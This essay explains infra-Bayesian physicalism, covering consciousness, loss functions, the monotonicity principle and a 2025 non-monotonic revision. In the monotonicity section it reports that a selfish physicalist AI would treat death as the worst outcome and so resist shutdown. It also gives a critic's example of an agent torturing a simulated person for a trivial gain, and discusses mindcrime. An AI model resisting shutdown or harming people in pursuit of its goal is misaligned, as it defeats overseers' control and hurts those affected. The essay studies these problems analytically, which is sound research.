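The critic who had asked about thick wires called the theory a "plausible guess" because it gives consistent answers to many philosophical questions. But it did not resolve their confusion about when a physical process carries out a computation. They wanted to start from their messy intuitions, find where those went wrong, and see why the theory was the obvious fix. They asked, for instance, whether logic or physics comes first, and whether a person who drinks alcohol switches to a different algorithm. They found the formalism neat, with hypotheses that cover programs as well as physics, but could not see how to get to it from the questions that puzzled them. The critic thought that to take the theory seriously, they would have to believe that the universe really contains an assignment of outputs to programs in addition to its physical state.

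The critic compared this with ethics. Someone may believe that either morality is objectively compelling or nothing matters. Telling them the correct theory of ethics does not help much, because many incorrect theories also come with confident and consistent answers. It would help to examine the belief with them step by step, so that they can see the mistake for themselves.

Kosoy answered that this was a job for somebody else. She said she instead judges a philosophical claim by looking for an elegant and coherent mathematical theory built around it. The theory should meet reasonable requirements and fit with other theories that deserve confidence. If it fails a compelling requirement, there should be a proof that no theory could meet it. She had rejected objective morality by this standard, partly because there is a coherent theory of agents with any goals. She agreed that explaining why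 people have certain intuitions provides valuable evidence, but said that the messy details of human psychology add a lot of noise. In a note written a year after the theory appeared, she still called *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* her best guess about how an agent that is part of the world should reason.

Kosoy's standards suit the problem she set out to solve. An agent needs some rule for finding its own code, and one can judge a rule by its mathematical properties without asking whether it feels right. The standards work less well for consciousness, because a theory can have every property on her list without mentioning what needs explaining, which is that red looks a certain way to somebody. The critic was not asking about qualia either, but the demand for a path from the puzzle to the answer is more compelling when the puzzle is about how things seem.

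### Which programs are experiences, and why are any of them felt?

The strongest claim about the theory and consciousness comes from a commenter on an essay about the hard problem of consciousness, the problem of why physical processes come with any feeling at all. The commenter found the essay "broadly resonant" with infra-Bayesian physicalism, and wrote that the theory gives algorithms a special status in what exists and that "this alone explains subjective experience". The commenter then asked whether Kosoy and Appel agreed. The claim is a reader's interpretation and goes well beyond Kosoy's remarks about qualia.

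It also proves too much, because the special status belongs to every program, including the one that multiplies 7 by 9. If that status is enough for experience, a pocket calculator has experiences. The essay endorsed a similar conclusion, that everything that exists is conscious, but did not claim that everything has a mind or feels pleasure and pain. Anyone who doubts that calculators have experiences needs a further condition to separate the programs that are experiences from the rest.

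Kosoy's theory does not explain experience. It can be used to determine which programs the universe runs, within the limits already described. An agent can also use it to identify which of those runs are its own, since they are the runs of its own source code. But this assumes that the agent is the kind of thing that has experiences. A thermostat's program also takes readings as input and returns an action, and the universe runs it on the input "19 degrees" in the same sense that it runs an agent's code on "a red room". So either the thermostat sees 19 degrees, or "seeing" here only means receiving an input.

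A further difficulty is that people don't know their own source code. Kosoy has replied that they can still use the theory, because a person who wants to follow its advice can carry out a procedure that has access to its own code. Kosoy has also replied that an outside assessor who knows an agent's source code can measure the agent's intelligence by the theory's standards, even if the agent doesn't know the code. Both replies concern decisions and behaviour. They don't identify the program whose running is a particular person's experience, or establish whether it is still the same program after the person drinks alcohol.

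That leaves the question of why running any program should feel like something. Kosoy has since renamed the theory "formal computational realism" and now says that it can be viewed as a rejection of physicalism, because a physical theory means nothing until one combines it with beliefs about mathematics. In her account, information about the computations that the universe contains is what fundamentally exists. A commenter on her review of the quantum article objected that this makes consciousness harder to explain. If matter seems unable to account for feeling, then information, which is more abstract, should do no better, since having information about something is not the same as experiencing it. A computationalist can answer that feeling is a certain kind of computation, so nothing remains to be explained. Kosoy's remarks about qualia fit that answer, but she does not argue for it, and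 the mathematics does not depend on whether it is true.

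## What can a physicalist agent care about, and can it count suffering as bad?

A loss function measures how bad an outcome is for an agent. A Cartesian agent's loss function depends only on the agent's own observations and actions, so the agent cannot directly care about someone it never observes. Kosoy told Filan that this is another fault of the standard model, since people care about suffering they never see.

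In her theory, the loss function depends on what programs output and on which facts about those outputs are manifest. An agent can therefore care whether the universe runs the program of a suffering person, even if the agent never receives information about that person. The theory's hardest problem turned out to be whether the agent can count that suffering as bad.

Physicalist agents all define their goals in terms of programs, so two agents with different sensors can have exactly the same goal. Kosoy and Appel see this as an advantage for alignment, because it could make a loss function easier to transfer from a person to an AI.

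### Turning goals into programs

Filan asked how to express some familiar goals in this form. Kosoy answered that a selfish agent can want the universe to run its own source code on an input in which it is having a nice bath and eating tasty food. A less selfish agent can care about programs that represent other people. It can also treat a whole society, including its people and their interactions, as one large computation, and want the universe to run the kind of society it likes.

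Kosoy and Appel work out one such goal, that of an agent that wants gliders in the Game of Life. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule, and a glider is a small pattern that travels across it. The agent's loss function is based on patches of the grid's history for which the universe runs the programs that compute each cell from earlier ones. A patch must include every earlier cell that influenced it. The agent calculates a loss for each patch by assuming the worst about everything outside it, then takes the lowest of these losses.

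A theory of physics is mathematically similar to such a grid, so Kosoy and Appel expect the same method to work for an agent that wants diamonds. They had not worked out how to handle physics that involves chance. They add that human values don't seem very different from a love of diamonds, because our brains contain an implicit "theory of people" that could be used in the same way as the theory of physics. Nobody has written that theory down, and it would have to include most of what people disagree about in ethics.

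An agent of this kind also cannot have certain goals. Filan imagined somebody who wants chairs if the world obeys classical physics but sofas if it obeys quantum physics. Kosoy said that in some sense her agents can't have this preference, because they value a simulation of a thing as much as the thing itself. She asked whether learning that the universe is made of strings instead of quarks should change how much she likes trees and happy people. Most people would probably say no, but that shows only that many of our values don't depend on what the universe is made of. Someone who wants to climb a real mountain, and not a perfect simulation of one, has a value that does.

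### What this implies for moral patients

The connection to moral patienthood is an inference from the formalism, since Kosoy does not present the theory as an account of moral patients. The theory makes every program a candidate and provides a way to form beliefs about which programs are running. The loss function then determines which ones matter. An agent could care about gliders and give no weight to people without contradicting anything in the mathematics. Kosoy has written that the loss function is ultimately subjective. Two agents could therefore agree about every program that runs in a shrimp's nervous system and still disagree about whether the shrimp is a moral patient.

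The theory does rule out some reasons for giving beings different weight. An agent can't give a being less weight because it is made of silicon or exists only inside a simulation. The agent also can't give a being more weight because several identical copies of it exist, since the number of copies is undefined.

A less obvious choice is which program to identify with a being. A recording can be enough to run a program that outputs only a person's words, so someone who thinks recordings can't suffer might instead care about a program that outputs each of the person's successive brain states. A recording isn't enough to run that program, because the same words are compatible with many different brain states. The reason for choosing it comes from a view of suffering, not from the theory.

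### Why the original agent cannot want a program not to run

In the original theory, an agent can never be certain that a program isn't running, and it judges every option by the worst case. It therefore can't act on a dislike of a program, because in the worst case the program is running somewhere whatever the agent does. If it likes a program, the worst case is that the program isn't running, and the agent can improve on that by running it.

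Kosoy and Appel prove a general version of this. Take any loss function L, and let u and v be situations in which all programs have the same outputs. Write v ≤ u if every fact that is manifest in u is also manifest in v. Now define a second loss function:

Lmax(u) = the largest value of L(v) among all v ≤ u

The agent's worst-case expected loss is the same under L and Lmax, so it makes the same choices with either.

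Suppose there are two programs, a happy life H and a life of suffering S, and someone gives the agent a sensible loss for each of the four possible situations.

| Programs running | Intended loss | Situations with at least these programs | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | All four | 10 |
| S only | 10 | S only, both | 10 |
| H only | −5 | H only, both | 5 |
| Both | 5 | Both | 5 |

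The agent's loss is 10 if H isn't running and 5 if it is, whether or not S is running, so the agent gains nothing by preventing S. Suppose someone offers to start H on the condition that S starts too. Under the intended losses, the agent should refuse because its loss would rise from 0 to 5, but it accepts because its actual loss falls from 10 to 5.

Since the agent behaves this way whatever loss function it has, Kosoy and Appel say one might as well require the loss function to have this form from the start. Under this requirement, called the monotonicity principle, running more programs never makes an outcome worse. The principle compares only situations in which programs have the same outputs. An agent may still prefer one output of a program to another, and it can influence the output if the program contains the agent's own code. Kosoy thinks this makes little difference.

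For a selfish agent, the principle makes death the worst possible outcome. In Kosoy and Appel's version, the agent's loss is that of its best-off copy, so extra copies can never increase it, however miserable they are. If the best-off copy's life ends early, the agent assumes the worst possible continuation. Kosoy and Appel note that this would make it harder to get a selfish AI to accept being shut down. For an unselfish agent, the worst outcome is similarly the destruction of everything it cares about, and creating another world, cut off from this one, is never bad on balance.

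### Fates worse than nothing

Filan illustrated the objection with two people, one who enjoys life and one who wishes they didn't exist. He suggested that the agent must want both to exist or neither. Kosoy agreed that it can't regard a program as bad and want it not to run, and called the principle the weirdest and most controversial part of the framework. A reader of the original article asked how it could model humans, who can easily imagine outcomes worse than death or the destruction of the universe. Kosoy's short answer was that she didn't know.

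Kosoy and Appel offer four possible responses, roughly in order of plausibility. They find it most plausible that perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but that humans are not perfect physicalists. Our ancestors had no need to be, and people took centuries to stop thinking of human minds as metaphysically special. A theory of human values might then have to describe Cartesian agents who live in a physicalist universe and have extra beliefs, such as which of several copies "I" will turn out to be. This could explain why people have the preferences they do, but an AI that obeyed the principle still couldn't act on those preferences.

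Another possibility is that the formalism is wrong. Kosoy and Appel mentioned an easy fix, keeping only the results of the bridge transform in which as few facts as possible are manifest. They objected that this conflicts with refinement, and they expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn.

They next suggest that an agent would rank death above the worst possible outcome. The agent has never died before, so if it is open-minded it will always give some probability to surviving death in some form, and some of these afterlives would be tolerable. A person who seems to prefer death to a terrible life might therefore just have a strong prior belief that death isn't the end. This is ingenious, but it gets many people's reasons wrong. Someone who is sure that death is the end can still prefer it to endless torture, often because it is the end.

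The least plausible response, in their ordering, is to accept the principle and its odd consequences as correct.

Kosoy and Appel also argue that the principle might do little harm in practice. They imagine an AI that learns a user's loss function and acts on the physicalist version of it, which can score whole worlds. A peaceful society and a cruel one are different computations, so the AI can assign the peaceful one a much lower loss and work to make the universe run it. This could go wrong in two ways. The AI might choose a future worse than nothing over the destruction of everything, but Kosoy and Appel say that if these are the only options, something has probably gone terribly wrong already. Or it might create several disconnected worlds, some good and some bad, and ignore the bad ones. They see little incentive for this unless the AI serves several users. It might then build a separate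 world for each, and one user's world could contain atrocities against a copy of another. They add that the argument needs more careful analysis.

A critic strongly rejected this sort of reassurance. He imagined an agent that can give a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing him for a hundred years. He assumed that torturing many identical copies of someone isn't proportionally worse than torturing one. The agent assumes the worst about everything it hasn't observed, so it supposes that the insides of quarks already contain countless copies of the same torture. Adding one more copy makes almost no difference, while the ice cream is a real gain, so the agent tortures the person. The critic concluded that the problem is with infra-Bayesianism itself, not only its physicalist version.

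Kosoy replied that the conclusion follows only if the agent's Knightian uncertainty allows that anything might be simulated somewhere. Infra-Bayesian physicalism makes this assumption because it gives the theory good mathematical properties when an agent refines its description of the world. She conjectured that those properties matter for learning but said nobody yet knew whether they were necessary. Her reply narrows the critic's claim about infra-Bayesianism, but his example still counts against the original physicalist theory.

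Another reader questioned assuming the worst. Random interference nearly always harms a healthy body or a working city, so pessimism is a sound rule there, but random sabotage would probably improve a place carefully designed to cause misery. The reader suggested, without offering proofs, measuring outcomes relative to the state that complete randomness would produce, and assuming that events tend towards that state rather than the worst one.

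In a review written a year after the article, Kosoy called the conflict between the monotonicity principle and human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. Every solution she knew of required "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

### How the 2025 revision removes the requirement

On 2 April 2025, Marcus Ogren published *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, in which he credits Kosoy with all of the mathematics. The article begins by defining what a reasonable belief about running programs looks like, without mentioning physics. Such a belief, called a computationalist hypothesis, is a set Θ of contributions over pairs (y, α) of program outputs and manifest facts. It has to meet two conditions, which resemble those of the bridge transform:

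1. Θ gives positive probability only to pairs in which y is an element of α.
2. If any function s tampers with the outputs in a contribution from Θ, with the same deletions as in the bridge transform, the result must also belong to Θ.

In symbols:

supp Θ ⊆ elΓ

χ (s × id)∗ Θ ⊆ Θ, for every s: Γ → Γ

Under the second condition, an agent can't be sure of a program's output unless the universe runs the program. If Θ allows that 7 × 9 is 63 and the manifest facts don't rule out 42, Θ must also allow that 7 × 9 is 42. Neither condition requires the agent to allow for extra, unseen programs running.

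Ogren calls the original operation the liberal bridge transform and builds a "conservative" one from it:

1. Apply the liberal transform to the agent's hypothesis about programs and physics.
2. Keep only the maximal contributions, meaning those that cannot be changed to make fewer facts manifest without leaving the set.
3. Apply every function s to each of these, with the same deletions as before, and collect the results.
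4. Add all mixtures of the results and the limits of those mixtures, then add every smaller contribution.

Step 2 removes monotonicity. In the example of the randomly flickering lamp, the liberal transform leaves open whether the program is running. With the conservative transform, an agent that has no idea what the program returns concludes that it isn't running. The remaining steps ensure that the result is a computationalist hypothesis.

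With the conservative transform, an agent can want a program not to run and act on that wish. Suppose it must decide whether to switch on a computer that would run S and display the result, and that nothing else in its hypothesis depends on S or H. In the original theory, its loss is 10 either way. With the transform, S isn't running if the computer stays off, so the agent compares a loss of 0 with a loss of 10 and leaves the computer off. It also refuses to start H and S together, which matches the intended losses. A selfish agent no longer has to judge its situation by its best-off copy alone.

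The change also matters for what alignment researchers call mindcrime, the harm an AI might do by simulating suffering people while reasoning. Ogren points out that a physicalist agent can often learn what it needs without a full simulation. Somebody who hates getting wet knows that a kiss in a thunderstorm would be unpleasant without working out the exact sensations, and an agent could similarly use rough rules instead of a detailed calculation. However, Ogren warns that a fear of mindcrime might interfere with learning, and suggests that the agent might have to disregard mindcrime on one trusted computer, which is disturbing if the people simulated there are moral patients.

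The definitions limit the agent's new freedom in two ways. An agent that already knows exactly what S outputs must still treat S as running. And if the agent's own hypothesis has Knightian uncertainty about whether hidden physics runs S, the worst case is again that S is running whatever the agent does. The conservative transform avoids adding hidden sufferers to every hypothesis, but it doesn't remove those a hypothesis already allows.

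The conservative transform loses part of the refinement property. Ogren gives an example with one program, two possible outputs and a physical world that can be in only one state. An agent that knows nothing about the output concludes that the program is certainly not running. If it then becomes certain of the output, it must conclude that the program certainly is running. Extra knowledge has introduced a possibility that the agent had ruled out. The lamp with the hidden chip raises the same problem. The original theory never let an agent be certain that a program of suffering isn't running. An agent that uses the conservative transform can be certain of this and later discover that the program was running all along.

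Ogren proves that the conservative transform leaves a computationalist hypothesis unchanged. The transform can therefore produce any such hypothesis, including one on which particular programs don't run. Mixtures and intersections of computationalist hypotheses are also computationalist. He regards these results as weak evidence that the new definitions capture a natural concept.

The revision develops the easy fix that Kosoy and Appel mentioned in 2021, and their worry that it would damage learning remains unanswered. Ogren calls the missing connection to learning theory the biggest hole in infra-Bayesian physicalism. The theory still needs a definition of regret (the gap between how well an agent does and how well it could have done) that physicalist agents can keep small by learning, and proofs that they do so. Ogren had not posted a sequel on the Alignment Forum by May 2026.
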